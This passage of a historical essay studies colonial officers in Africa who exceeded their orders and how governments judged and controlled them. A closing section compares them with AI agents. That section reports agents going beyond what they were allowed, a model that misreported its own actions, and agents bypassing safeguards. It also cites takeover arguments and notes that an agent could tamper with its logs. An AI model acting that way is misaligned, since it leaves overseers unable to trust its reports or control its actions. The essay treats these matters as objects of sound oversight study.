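Others wrote as though they were freeing Africans from tyrants. Louis Faidherbe, who had governed Senegal before the conquest of the Sudan, described Samori as a mere slave dealer with an army of cruel fanatics. Étienne Péroz, an officer who wrote a memoir of serving in the Sudan, thought Samori a tyrant but also a brilliant commander who had brought deep peace to his country after fifteen years of war. It is hard to believe that opposition to slavery was the main motive of officers who paid their own soldiers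 in captives. D'Andurain and Krause regard most talk of helping the conquered as justification after the fact, but they think those who wrote some of the better studies of local peoples sincerely believed in what they were doing.

Colonel Monteil, another veteran of the region, wrote that African chiefs were greedy for plunder and always wanted war, to keep up their subjects' fighting spirit. Critics in France said something similar about the officers. Kane describes a French public that was largely indifferent to the colonies and saw conquest as a waste of time, money and lives that served only the careers and glory of a few ambitious men. These critics had political reasons to say so, and neither their view nor the officers' own statements are a direct record of the officers' motives.

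There is better evidence that officers enjoyed fame. Publishers such as Hachette and Flammarion wanted exotic stories, and Kane thinks celebrity and material gain help explain why so many officers turned their private papers into books. A commercial publisher released Archinard's official report on his 1890–91 campaign in 1891. The Saint-Cyr cadets of 1898–1900, whose class history Boÿ has written, named their class after Jean-Baptiste Marchand, who had just led an expedition across Africa to Fashoda on the upper Nile. Marchand had enlisted as a private in 1883 and ended his career as a general.

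The race between Bonnier and Boiteux for Timbuktu suggests that rivalry also mattered, since one was a marine gunner and the other a naval officer. The services were also competing in Paris. In February 1891, a few weeks after Archinard entered Nioro, the government proposed moving the marine troops from the navy to the war ministry. Trigoche, who wanted to go further, accused the navy of trying to take over parts of the defence of France itself. The marines' uncertain future gave them reason to show what they could do, though this is an inference, and their officers had already been advancing for ten years. Kane nonetheless describes the Sudan officers as a group with a common ideology and a strong esprit de corps, who had to present a united front to win over traders and the Church.

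Patriotism is the hardest motive to test because it rarely conflicted with ambition. An officer who took a town for France believed he was serving his country, and he also improved his own prospects. Some officers also liked the power that conquest gave them even without promotion. In 1891 France divided upper Tonkin into military territories, and D'Andurain and Krause describe the colonels and lieutenant-colonels in charge as true autocrats with the powers of a general.

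### Was promotion the motive?

The careers of the six French generals would show that disobedience helped officers advance only if obedient officers did less well. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 200 officers exceeded their orders and that ten of the 50 became generals. If 30 of the other 150 also became generals, both groups had the same one-in-five chance, even though a historian could list ten disobedient generals.

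No one seems to have published a count showing whether officers who seized territory rose faster than those who stayed where they were told. The nearest quantitative work is on colonial governors and addresses different questions. *Attaining Autonomy in the Empire* (Viallet-Thévenin and Chambru, 2022) uses the careers of 637 French governors between 1830 and 1960 to study how they became a distinct profession. *Social Mobility inside a Colonial Empire* compares the social origins of French colonial governors with those of prefects, the officials who ran the departments of France.

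Individual cases suggest that officers could succeed while obeying orders. Gallieni rose at least as high as Archinard. Marchand became famous through an expedition that Paris had ordered. Trentinian, who sent Klobb after Voulet when the ministry told him to, was a general commanding troops in 1914. Rewards could also go to everyone who had taken part in a campaign. In July 1893 parliament created a Colonial Medal, with a clasp for Senegal and the Sudan, and the government made it available for operations as far back as 1827, according to Les Tirailleurs' *Campagnes de 1830 à 1907*. The medal was created too late to have motivated Archinard's advances on Ségou or Nioro.

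Deaths distort the record in the other direction, because colonial service killed many officers before they could become generals, whether or not they had obeyed. Bonnier died with eleven other officers and about seventy of his men, and Klobb died carrying out his orders. The class history of La Saint-Cyrienne for 1880–82 mentions François Pierron, a lieutenant in the Foreign Legion who died in Tonkin in 1886, aged 24 or 25. An officer considering a career overseas would have known of men like him. Some may have thought faster promotion worth the risk, but an officer who wanted above all to live to be a general had good reason to stay in France.

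The dates of some rewards also count against a simple link between exceeding orders and being rewarded. Lugard already held the highest post in Northern Nigeria when he planned the attack on Kano, and he had been knighted in 1901. Joalland became a captain when he took over Voulet's mission, but he did not become a brigadier general until 1929, thirty years after Dankori. Meynier lost an arm in the First World War and retired with the same rank in 1935. By then both men had many years of other service, including a world war, so their final rank is very weak evidence of what they had hoped to gain in 1899.

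## Telling disobedience from tacit approval

When Paris promoted Joffre after Timbuktu, it may have been rewarding him even though he had disobeyed its governor, or it may have wanted the city all along and been glad that somebody had taken it. A superior gives tacit approval when he consents to an act without saying so, which leaves him free to deny that he ordered it. Such consent seldom leaves a written record, so historians have to infer it from what a government did before and after the conquest.

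### Four tests

The agent's orders are the obvious starting point, if they were explicit and reached him before he acted. A minister's speeches are a poor substitute. In 1881 the official Michaux warned Admiral Cloué that Borgnis-Desbordes's instructions were less peaceful than what Cloué had told parliament. Anyone who knew only the speeches would have thought the officer more disobedient than he was.

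It is usually easier to find out whether the capital supplied men and money. In 1872 the French ministry of public instruction gave a Saharan expedition 2,000 francs and the foreign ministry refused to contribute, according to *French Policy and the Origins of the Scramble for West Africa*. By February 1880 ministers were asking parliament to support a railway programme costing 120 million francs, some of it from private firms. Spending on this scale shows that ministers wanted France to advance, but not that they wanted every town an officer took. In July 1880 parliament considered a grant of 100,000 francs for the explorer Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza. Anderson nevertheless counts the Congo, which Brazza claimed that September, as an unauthorized acquisition. These facts are consistent, because a government could fund an exploration without ordering an annexation.

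A government's reaction to the first news is useful because ministers have had little time to adjust their story. But historians can read too much into acceptance. In *Patterns of Inadvertent Expansion, 1816–2014*, Anderson warns against assuming that a government must have wanted a territory because it acquired it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government keeps 90 per cent of the conquests it secretly wanted and 70 per cent of those it did not. A historian who began by thinking the two equally likely, and then learned that the government had kept a territory, should put the chance of secret approval at

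0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56 per cent

This is hardly more than the 50 per cent he started with. If the government had refused the territory, the chance would have fallen to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25 per cent, so he would learn more from a refusal than from an acceptance.

Finally, historians can ask whether the government changed the agent's powers. A minister who distrusts an officer can take away his troops or narrow his instructions, while one who gives him more authority is probably content with what he did. It also matters whether the same minister stayed in office. Paris seems to have punished Borgnis-Desbordes in 1881 but rewarded him in 1882, partly because the new minister, Admiral Jauréguiberry, disagreed with his predecessor, Cloué.

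### Ministers or officers

Newbury and Kanya-Forstner argue that the French advance in West Africa began with ministers in Paris in 1879–80. Ten years earlier the navy ministry had seriously considered abandoning its fort at Médine, on the upper Senegal, and had kept it only because the governor objected. Now ministers were willing to claim territory and pay for the soldiers and administration it required. Newbury and Kanya-Forstner give most of the responsibility to Jauréguiberry and to Charles de Freycinet, who was minister of public works and then prime minister.

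Much of Newbury and Kanya-Forstner's argument depends on dates. Historians had commonly dated the change to 1882–83, when Britain occupied Egypt and the French public became more enthusiastic about Africa. If ministers had committed themselves three years earlier, neither development can have started the advance. They also find that changes in French politics, foreign relations and pressure from merchants do not adequately explain the advance. They give more weight to public opinion and to agents in Africa, but conclude that ministers made the crucial decisions.

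The other main account emphasizes the officers, and its best-known statement is *The Conquest of the Western Sudan: A Study of French Military Imperialism*. Kanya-Forstner published both this book and the article in the same year, so he evidently did not think the two explanations excluded each other. The thesis behind the book covers 1879 to 1899, while the article concentrates on the years up to 1883.

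Klein likewise says the Sudan was a "military fief" for a generation, and that its commanders often ignored instructions and made their own policy. He finds no clear economic need for the conquest. One commander, Frey, called the Sudan "a country without resources" and thought its only lucrative trade was in slaves. This evidence makes it harder to argue that Paris kept advancing for the sake of commerce. It doesn't count against the ministers' role in 1880, because they could have sincerely believed in a trade that hardly existed.

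The evidence supports each account for different years. Ministers began the advance in 1879–80, but in 1881 Borgnis-Desbordes went further than Cloué allowed. The following year Jauréguiberry took the lead again. On 25 January 1883, a week before the troops reached Bamako, he wrote to the foreign minister that France should develop its influence alongside Britain's to benefit its trade. That letter was about policy on the coast, but it suggests he wanted expansion for his own reasons. The officers' account fits best after 1888, when Archinard decided for himself how far to go.

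### Lobbies and divided ministries

*Republicanism, Railway Imperialism, and the French Empire in Africa, 1879–1889* (2011) questions how independently the ministers of 1879 acted, arguing that the African railway schemes came from an understanding between railway companies and republican politicians. The companies wanted lines mainly in territory France already held, and supported expansion only as a tactic. The finance ministry complained that the Treasury bore all the risks of the line between Dakar and Saint-Louis in Senegal, since the companies might earn less but could not lose money.

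If this is right, the railway votes are weaker evidence that politicians wanted a conquest, because some politicians may have been voting for contracts. The article's notes show that the companies had close ties to banks and politicians. In 1880, for example, five representatives of the main-line railways sat on the board of France's largest bank. Such ties gave the companies a way to influence policy, but don't prove that they determined it.

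Outside pressure could also make ministers feel unable to refuse an agent's claim. When Brazza's Congo treaty was awaiting ratification in the autumn of 1882, Paris newspapers campaigned for it so strongly that one said ratification could be considered a fait accompli. Officials at the navy ministry called the campaign blackmail. Parliament approved the treaty, but the vote alone does not show whether ministers had wanted the Congo or had given in to the press.

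Andrew and Kanya-Forstner (1978), in *France, Africa, and the First World War*, call the organized colonial lobby "diminutive" and write that even in 1914 the empire was of only trivial interest to French people and their governments. This indifference probably helped the lobby, since few politicians cared enough about Africa to oppose it consistently.

Because governments were divided, an agent could obey one superior while defying another, so calling him obedient or disobedient is incomplete without naming the superior. Rhodes's column entered Mashonaland with the High Commissioner's authority, although the Colonial Secretary had doubts about it. Bonnier defied his civilian governor, but his promotion depended largely on military superiors.

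### Six cases

The table applies the four tests to six cases and names the document that best settles each one, or would do so.

| Case | Orders beforehand | Men and money | First reaction | Powers afterwards | Deciding document | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamako, 1883 | Occupy the town | State troops and railway funds | Paris kept it and promoted the commander | Wider | Ministerial decision of 21 August 1882 | Authorized |
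| Ségou, 1890 | Uncertain | State troops | Paris kept it | Much the same until 1893 | Archinard's instructions for 1889–90 | Tolerated, possibly approved |
| Timbuktu, 1894 | Return to Ségou | State troops, sent out before the governor arrived | The governor dismissed Bonnier and Joffre, but Paris kept the city | Bonnier died, and Joffre stayed in command | Grodet's order to return | Disobedience, later accepted |
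| East Africa, 1885 | A warning that Peters travelled at his own risk | Private | Berlin waited, then granted a charter | Wider | Foreign ministry's letter of 3 October 1884 | A private claim that Berlin adopted |
| Jameson Raid, 1895–96 | Leave to gather police at the border, but not to start without a rising | Company police and private money | London disowned it | Narrower | Chamberlain's cable of 29 December 1895 | Unauthorized, though Chamberlain very probably knew of the planned rising |
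| Kano, 1903 | Consent to the attack | State troops | Questions, then consent | Unchanged at first | Onslow's telegram of 8 January 1903 | Authorized on false information |

The capture of Ségou is the hardest case to classify. Publications from the time suggest that the authorities were happy to be associated with Archinard's campaigns. In 1891 the state press printed his *Le Soudan français en 1889-1890*, a military report on the season in which he took the town. At about the same time, the under-secretary for the colonies had Archinard's map *Soudan français* published so that readers could follow his next campaign. An inset showed his marches in Samori's territory in April 1891.

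Archinard also kept the power to make and remove kings. According to *Conflicts of Colonialism*, the French executed Mari Jara, his first choice to rule Ségou, within a few weeks, and Archinard appointed another ruler. The ministry does not seem to have tried hard to restrain him at this stage. But it may have approved of the capture of Ségou only afterwards, so his instructions for that season matter more than the publicity.

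Peters's inland claims in East Africa are hard to classify as either disobedience or tacit approval, because the foreign ministry's officials neither forbade them in their letter nor promised to protect them.

### Anderson's coding of 1883

Anderson lists southern French Sudan as an unauthorized acquisition and dates it to February 1883, the month Borgnis-Desbordes occupied Bamako. If the entry refers to Bamako, the coding is hard to defend, because Jauréguiberry had ordered the occupation nearly six months earlier. That order should make the acquisition intentional under Anderson's rule. Parliament had also voted money for the railway that the campaign was meant to serve.

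Anderson's *A Theory of Inadvertent Expansion* describes intentional expansion as planned by leaders, including where and when to expand, how much land to take and how to take it. Paris had chosen the place and the season. Borgnis-Desbordes decided much of the rest, and attacked Murgula and Daba on the way, but commanders in ordinary authorized wars also make such decisions.

One possible defence of the coding is that the entry stands for the whole advance since 1881, including the attacks on Goubanko and Samori's army, which did break orders. Another is that, according to the notes to *Inadvertent Expansion*, separating one acquisition from the next was especially difficult for French and British expansion in Africa. But a single yes-or-no code cannot describe a conquest that the government alternately forbade and ordered.

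The other defence depends on who first suggested the advance. *Patterns of Inadvertent Expansion, 1816–2014* at one point describes the task as finding out whether the initiative came from the capital or the periphery, although its formal rule is based on who authorized the acquisition. Borgnis-Desbordes spent the summer of 1882 in Paris arguing for an advance on Bamako, so some of the initiative was his. But an officer who persuades his minister and then receives an order is acting with authorization. If an officer's initiative were enough to make an operation unauthorized, many ordinary military plans would qualify.

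Recoding this entry as authorized would lower the unauthorized share of all acquisitions only from 21.9 to 21.5 per cent. The change would matter more for the French Sudan, which has just two entries. Timbuktu, a much clearer case of disobedience, has no entry of its own.

### Boasts, denials and missing papers

Agents and ministers both had reasons to mislead, and their reasons changed with circumstances. Peters exaggerated Berlin's approval in 1884 and his own defiance in 1917, so both statements are weak evidence without the ministry's files.

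Ministers who faced protests abroad or in parliament benefited from appearing to have had little choice. In 1884 the French prime minister, Jules Ferry, said of Indochina that "events have more often shaped our policy" than policy had shaped events. Anderson places the remark at the head of *Inadvertent Expansion in Southeast Asia*. It was partly true of Tonkin, but it also let Ferry play down his responsibility for the war there.

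After a popular success, however, a ministry had reason to hide any disobedience. In 1884 the French navy ministry issued *Sénégal et Niger*, two volumes on the advance of 1879 to 1883, which a library catalogue credits to Borgnis-Desbordes. The catalogue gives him the dates of a man born in 1895, so the attribution may be wrong. If it is correct, the ministry let an officer it had reprimanded write the official history of his own campaigns. The starting date of 1879 fits Newbury and Kanya-Forstner's argument, but such a book is a poor source of evidence about disobedience.

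These biases make it hard to tell whether historians count too many cases of disobedience or too few. Destroyed papers do not support either side. Rhodes's company, for example, destroyed its copies of the telegrams about the raid, but those telegrams could have incriminated Rhodes, Chamberlain or both.

The most useful documents are usually those their writers did not expect outsiders to read, such as Michaux's warning to Cloué or Chamberlain's notes to his officials. Some of these never entered a ministry's files. In February 1888 Gallieni wrote from the Sudan to Eugène Étienne, a politician who had handled Senegal's affairs in Paris the previous autumn. The letter is among Étienne's private papers, so a historian who searched only the colonial archives would miss it.

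## When governments recalled officers or refused their gains

Seven years before Gallieni wrote to Étienne, the French government had refused to ratify his treaty with Ahmadu, the Tukulor ruler. *Inadvertent Expansion* attributes the refusal to the treaty's terms.

Nicholas Anderson describes Gallieni's actions as a unilateral annexation of Senegal, but this is hard to reconcile with the treaty. France already held the Senegalese coast, and the treaty recognized Ahmadu's inland empire as sovereign. By refusing to ratify it, ministers avoided a promise not to invade and gave up hardly any land. They had learned the terms from Gallieni himself and did not hold them against him, since he later commanded in the Sudan. The refusal did not help Ahmadu's subjects, because French troops were already advancing and had one less reason to stop without a ratified treaty.

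Governments' responses to unauthorized conquests were often less clear-cut than Anderson's account suggests. In that account, a government that rejects a conquest either tells its agent to return the land or leaves him without support.

### Mizon on the Benue

In August 1890 Britain and France agreed on a line from Say, on the Niger, to Lake Chad, with the French sphere to the north. The agreement conflicted with the plans of a group of French merchants, journalists and politicians who were sending private expeditions towards the lake, hoping that their government would later adopt the results. According to Flint's *Sir George Goldie and the Making of Nigeria* (1960), they gave Lieutenant Louis Mizon, a naval officer, the route up the Benue, the Niger's main eastern tributary, which lay well south of the line.

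Mizon entered the Niger that October with 25 armed men and a cannon on his launch, without telling the Royal Niger Company, which governed the river. After local people attacked him, the company towed him to its headquarters and tried to stop him from landing anywhere else. Paris assured London that his mission was "purely scientific", and the Foreign Office made Goldie let him through. He reached Yola, the capital of the emirate of Adamawa, stayed about four months, and came home in 1892, where he received the Legion of Honour. Étienne publicly declared that Mizon had added Adamawa to France. Cambier (1952) writes in a short biography, *Mizon (Louis-Alexandre-Antoine)*, that the emir signed a treaty of protection on this visit. Flint finds that Mizon failed to get one, and a later witness said the emir had given him 48 hours to leave.

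Mizon's second expedition, that August, looked much more like a government expedition. The French parliament voted 100,000 of the 135,000 francs in cash that Flint lists, and French firms supplied goods worth about 250,000 more. Mizon took about a hundred armed men and two ships with quick-firing guns. Goldie asked the Foreign Office to stop the expedition, but the new foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, was already arguing with his colleagues over Uganda. Rosebery let it pass on a French assurance that its aims were commercial and scientific.

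Mizon ran his ship aground in Muri, an emirate down-river from Yola whose ruler was hostile to the company. To get a treaty, he agreed to help the emir catch slaves. On Christmas Day 1892 he directed thirty salvoes at the village of Kwana from three hundred yards, and his men stormed it. The attack killed fifty people and wounded a hundred, and the emir enslaved some 250 women and children. Mizon and his backers later accepted these facts, but argued that he had been helping an ally under a treaty of protection and that local custom made it impossible to stop captives from being enslaved.

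The French public learned of the attack from the expedition's surgeon, Henri Ward, who had gone home ill. *L'Intransigeant* printed his story on 5 May 1893, 131 days after the attack. Ward said Mizon's second-in-command had begged him to make the attack public. The French colonial office asked editors to suppress the story, but the radical papers refused. The editor of *La Libre Parole*, which took Mizon's side, fought a duel with Ward and shot him in the knee.

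Goldie demanded £100,000 for the victims. French diplomats admitted that Mizon's conduct was "outrageous" but quibbled for weeks before their government recalled him. Because the Niger Company delivered the letters of recall, Mizon had an excuse to call them forgeries. By then he had moved to Yola, where he gave the emir silk and sold him forty rifles and two cannon. On 25 August the emir signed a treaty accepting French protection. Mizon did not leave until 22 September, 140 days after Ward's story appeared, and the company seized the ship he left behind.

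After Mizon's recall, Goldie used German alarm about the French to arrange a partition of Adamawa between Britain and Germany later in 1893. According to a press report on entreprises-coloniales.fr, Mizon still denied at a meeting of his backers' company that the Niger Company had any rights in Adamawa. His career survived the recall, and Cambier records that he became the French resident at Majunga, in Madagascar, in December 1895. He died at sea in 1899 on his way to govern French Somaliland.

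Anderson's theory explains part of this, because keeping Adamawa would have meant a quarrel with Britain. But Britain already had the same claim in 1892, when the French parliament paid for the second expedition. The scandal came later, and probably made it easier for ministers to give up a man whom crowds had cheered in Paris a year earlier.

### Informants and their interests

Ward plainly despised Mizon, but he is a good witness because the other side accepted the main facts. Goldie was a less straightforward informant. Flint writes that Goldie already knew something of what Mizon was doing and kept quiet to give him "rope enough to hang himself". Flint's evidence is a letter from the company to the Foreign Office dated 16 December 1892, nine days before the attack on Kwana, so it cannot show when Goldie learned of that attack. The letter raises the possibility that British officials also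 knew more than they disclosed.

London relied heavily on the company for news of its French rivals. According to Hansard, Sir Edward Grey, a Foreign Office minister, told the Commons in March 1895 that the company had informed the government of two French expeditions in its territory, and in May he answered another member's question about a French fort on the Niger by again passing on what the company's agent had reported.

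The company had rivals in Liverpool, whose merchants traded on the coast and resented its monopoly. On 13 September 1893 the city's newspapers printed a letter from a W. E. Jinks. He alleged that Africans in the charge of company employees, short of food and water, had laid down their arms and asked to go home, and that 18 of them were then killed. A member of Parliament raised the charge two days later, according to Hansard. One of the accused was a Mr Wallace, apparently the William Wallace who was then trying to get Mizon out of Yola and later became Lugard's deputy.

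Ministers could also ignore a timely warning. In October 1891 Liverpool traders told the Foreign Office that the company's customs post on Oguta Lake would ruin the people of Brass, who had long carried goods between the coast and the Niger, and lead to serious trouble. The Foreign Office answered that cutting out middlemen was bound to cause "some discontent". The traders were easy to dismiss because they had lost business themselves, but Sir Claude Macdonald, the government's own consul-general, was also asking for better terms for the middlemen. Sir Percy Anderson, who handled African affairs at the Foreign Office, expected opposition to the company's monopoly to grow, but in a memorandum of August 1892 he called this "a detail" because Britain had secured the region.

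In January 1895 men from Brass attacked the company's headquarters at Akassa. It was only after the attack that the company drew up a plan to open markets it had closed to them. According to Hansard, George Curzon told the Commons in June 1896 that the plan needed the consent of the Brass king, Koko. But Koko had refused to meet any British official since the attack, and the British had deposed him.

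African rulers sent appeals of their own. In February 1893 the emir of Yola wrote to Wallace, asking him to forward the letter to the company's governor and "the Queen of all England". He wanted protection from the French in Muri, and asked that no foreigners be let in without the company's consent. After signing the company's treaty in May, he said in a speech that he thought it barred the company from, among other things, employing runaway slaves or letting Christian preachers stay at its stations. The printed form he had signed ceded his whole territory "for ever". His treaty with Mizon three months later suggests that he was using each power to hold off the other.

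Khama, Sebele and Bathoen, the Tswana rulers who came to London in 1895 with the missionary W. C. Willoughby, appealed before Britain had handed their country to Rhodes's company. While Chamberlain was on holiday, they toured Britain, speaking in chapels and to temperance societies, which admired Khama's ban on alcohol. In November they won large reserves under the Crown in return for giving up land for Rhodes's railway and accepting a new tax. Bismarck had sent warships when the Sultan of Zanzibar protested to Berlin in 1885. The Tswana rulers did better at least partly because they had found supporters among British voters, whom Chamberlain could not ignore so easily. Their agreement still left Jameson his base on the border, but after his raid London kept the rest of the protectorate from the company as well.

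### Peters before a disciplinary court

Missionaries also helped bring down Carl Peters. In 1891 and 1892, as imperial commissioner near Kilimanjaro, he ordered the hangings of Mabruk, an African servant, and Jagodia, a young woman he had kept as a concubine. His critics said he had acted out of sexual jealousy. Missionaries in the area heard about the hangings and the news reached Berlin, but the first inquiries led to no punishment.

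August Bebel, the Social Democratic leader, revived the case in March 1896 when he attacked Peters in the Reichstag, the German parliament. Bebel relied partly on a letter that Peters had supposedly written to a British bishop. Nobody ever produced the letter, but the hangings were not in doubt. In April 1897 a disciplinary court dismissed Peters from state service.

The charges against Peters concerned his conduct as an official. They did not cover the 1884 treaties, on which Germany based its claim to the territory, or the villages he had burned on his march of 1889–90, when he held no office. Berlin had refused the treaties from that march for diplomatic reasons. Germany could therefore dismiss Peters for two killings and still keep the territory that had made him famous. Wilhelm II restored his title in 1905.

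### Lyautey stays at Ras el-Aïn

In June 1904 General Hubert Lyautey, who commanded a district on the Algerian side of the border with Morocco, occupied Ras el-Aïn, a settlement on the Moroccan side. The French government had already let the army advance in this region. In 1901, according to *Europe and Africa*, France agreed to help the sultan restore order in eastern Morocco, and in October 1903 it accepted a post near Béchar, further south. But Lyautey's move was badly timed, because France had reached an agreement with Britain over Morocco that April and was trying to persuade the sultan to consent to it.

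The sultan's government protested, and Théophile Delcassé, now foreign minister, had Paris order a withdrawal. Lyautey replied that leaving would betray the tribes that had trusted France, and threatened to resign. Charles Jonnart, the governor-general of Algeria, supported him, and the government let the troops stay for the time being. The episode was part of a longer conflict between Delcassé and Lyautey, the subject of *Rival Approaches to Morocco* (1968).

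The French were still there in January 1906. Lyautey and Pein (1906), in *Reconnaissance du groupe mobile de Berguent (Sud-Oranais)*, describe a week's reconnaissance by a mobile force from Berguent, the French name for Ras el-Aïn. A cavalry journal published their account, with maps, that March. The army probably would not have publicized the post if it still expected to leave.

Ten years earlier, Delcassé had sent Grodet, a civilian, to restrain the army in the Sudan, but he failed because the officers ignored him. Jonnart was also a civilian, but he wanted much the same thing as Lyautey. A civilian governor could restrain an officer only if he disagreed with the officer and could make him obey.

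Lyautey later carried out only part of another order. In July 1914, when he was resident-general in Morocco, the war minister told him to prepare to abandon all but the main cities and ports and to send his seasoned troops to France. He sent troops but held on to the interior.

### Lugard under the Liberals

The Colonial Office watched Lugard more closely after the Liberals took office in December 1905, with Lord Elgin as Colonial Secretary and Winston Churchill as his junior minister. Early in 1906 Lugard proposed an expedition against the Munshi, now usually called the Tiv, who had destroyed a Niger Company store at Abinsi on the Benue. An official report in The London Gazette traces the trouble to a quarrel between Hausa and Nupe traders and the local Jukun, who called in the Munshi. The Munshi killed about 80 of the traders and carried off another 180 as slaves. Churchill objected to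 the bloodshed that came with every West African campaigning season, and the government in London wanted to keep the expedition small.

Such control did little to limit reprisals in territory Britain already claimed. That February, rebels at Satiru, near Sokoto, killed several British officers and some of their men. In March a British force, helped by Sokoto's troops, destroyed the village and killed about 2,000 people.

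Lugard resigned later that year, but his resignation is weak evidence that London forced him out over his expeditions. He had wanted to govern the protectorate from London for part of each year, and Elgin rejected the plan. Officials disliked it partly because a governor with an office in London would have encroached on their authority. Lugard later governed Hong Kong and returned to Nigeria in 1912.

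### What each instrument could do

| Instrument | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Recall or dismissal | A weak threat, since careers often recovered | Removed Archinard and Mizon in 1893 |
| Control of money and troops | Postponed the attack on Benin | Parliaments usually paid for posts already built |
| Civilian governor | Grodet could not stop Bonnier | Jonnart defended Lyautey's post |
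| Telegraph | Let London question Lugard before he marched on Kano | Carried the order against Voulet to the Sudan in about five days |
| Inquiry | Little effect | Ended Peters's state service and cost Bower his job |
| Loss of a charter | Gave Goldie a reason to avoid surprising London | Ended the Niger Company's rule, but Britain kept the land |

Recall was a weak deterrent partly because only agents who valued a long career feared losing one. Hill notes that disease killed so many of the Royal African Company's agents that almost none renewed their two- or three-year contracts. The promise of future pay therefore gave the company little influence over them. French officers in the 1890s had better prospects, but many also spent only a few seasons in one command.

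A budget limit could fail even when it looked strict. By the early 1890s the Foreign Office had not received accounts from the Niger Company for four years. When asked for them, Goldie sent figures showing revenue of slightly under £70,000, and officials proposed £70,000 as the yearly maximum. He then produced the accounts for 1891, which showed more than £100,000. They settled on a limit of £90,000 for each of the years 1894 and 1895. According to Flint, the limit applied to total revenue and not to the rate of tax, so the company could stay within it by raising duties until trade fell, which also hurt its competitors. Officials knew this, but the limit spared them from examining the company's budget every year.

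Agents were mostly held back beforehand by restraints they could not get round on their own, such as the shortage of troops that delayed the attack on Benin, or a superior on the spot, as Macdonald was for Moor. Agreements with other powers had more mixed results. Bismarck's promises to Britain had made Peters's treaties of 1890 almost worthless before he signed them. The line that Britain and France drew that year seems to have restrained the French explorer Monteil, who apparently did no more than collect information south of it, but it did not restrain Mizon.

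It is harder to judge whether control reduced violence. Mizon was arming the emir of Yola and having the emir's soldiers drilled, so his recall may have prevented more raids like the one on Kwana. But violence often continued under a different commander. Klobb was sent to remove Voulet, not to end the mission, which continued after both men were dead. Governments also authorized violent campaigns themselves. In 1901 British troops drove the emir of Yola from his capital, eight years after he had asked the Queen for protection. Germany dismissed Peters, but its suppression of the Maji Maji rising in East Africa from 1905 to 1907 killed tens of thousands of people, many of them through famine.

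The Tswana reserves are better evidence that control could prevent bloodshed. Rhodes's company never governed them. In the neighbouring territory it governed, the Ndebele and Shona rose in 1896 and thousands died. But Khama had been a British ally for years, so war in his country was less likely anyway.

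## What the comparison with AI agents supports

None of the controls on colonial officers gave a government a full record of what an officer had done or let it change his habits before sending him out again. Developers of AI agents can do both, at least in part. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that uses websites and other software to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Like a frontier officer, it acts for someone who is not there to watch, and it sometimes goes further than that person allowed.

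The comparison is only about how delegation fails, not how much harm it causes. In the main AI case discussed here, an agent read statistics and file names on an Australian government website, while Voulet's column killed thousands of people.

### Conquistadors, contracts and an economist's objection

No one seems to have published a comparison between AI agents and colonial officers who disobeyed. The nearest historical work is about conquest. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) uses Spanish and Portuguese conquests to argue that a small group can overcome much larger societies without starting out stronger than all of them combined. Kokotajlo wrote that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that further reading had not changed his opinion.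 His American examples are weaker evidence because epidemics killed many of the people who might have resisted.

Kokotajlo was asking how the Spaniards won, but Cortés would also suit the question of why Spain could not control them. He sailed from Cuba in 1519 after its governor had tried to cancel his command, and the crown later made him governor of what he had conquered.

The officers of the Scramble are a poor guide to AI takeover because their power depended on their states, as Voulet found when he renounced France. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell asking how people can keep power over systems more powerful than themselves. Voulet's fate does not answer that question, because an AI system would not need human soldiers in the way Voulet did.

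Lawyers and economists have compared AI with human agents more directly. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) likened the instructions people give an AI system to a contract that cannot cover every contingency. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) combined the economics of delegation with the law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf. He found that the problems studied in these fields carry over to AI much better than their remedies do.

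The economist Robin Hanson used the same literature to argue against alarm. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described systems that gain influence by gaming whatever standard people apply, until people lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that this fear does not fit economists' work on agency failures, where models usually predict modest losses.

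But that result depends partly on the models' assumptions. Most of them assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that a court will enforce the contract, and very few include an agent more capable than the principal. A model that leaves out unforeseen actions cannot show that they are unlikely. In the African conquests, at least one of these assumptions failed, since Hicks Beach had no court that could hold Frere to his instructions, and the agency losses were large. The conquests are a reason not to rely heavily on Hanson's objection, though they do not make Christiano's scenario likely.

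### What the developer can see

Kolt points out that anyone hiring an AI agent has limited information about its abilities beforehand and may find it hard to tell afterwards whether it did the work properly. The agent also reads sources that its principal never sees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an owner who can see that an agent has placed forty orders but not what led it to place them.

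The same work borrows a standard definition from economics, in which

cost of delegating = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Bonding here means limits built into the agent, and residual loss is what the principal loses because the agent still makes different decisions than the principal would. Giving an agent wider powers reduces monitoring but increases the residual loss. Lord Onslow made this tradeoff when he gave Lugard full discretion over Kano.

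The main difference is in the records available. London depended largely on Frere for its news of the Zulus. A developer can log every page an agent opens and every command it issues, so it need not rely on the agent's own account, which can be wrong. Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra, a model the American developer OpenAI was testing that year, did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

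A log is useful only if the agent cannot tamper with it and somebody reads it. At Kayes in 1893, officers removed the code books so that Governor Grodet could not read the army's telegrams. Some American banks now keep passwords and activity records out of their AI agents' reach, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), although no incident of this kind had yet occurred at a bank.

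Logs are also better evidence of actions than of reasons. Kolt says scientists don't yet know how to find out what a model "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that an AI agent can change after delegation, so older logs may be a poor guide to how it behaves now.

People outside the company usually cannot see the logs. The security firm Manifold compiled 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents caused harm their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 12 per cent of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24 per cent fully explained the cause. Logging has helped developers learn what their agents did much more than it has helped outsiders.

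### Aims of its own

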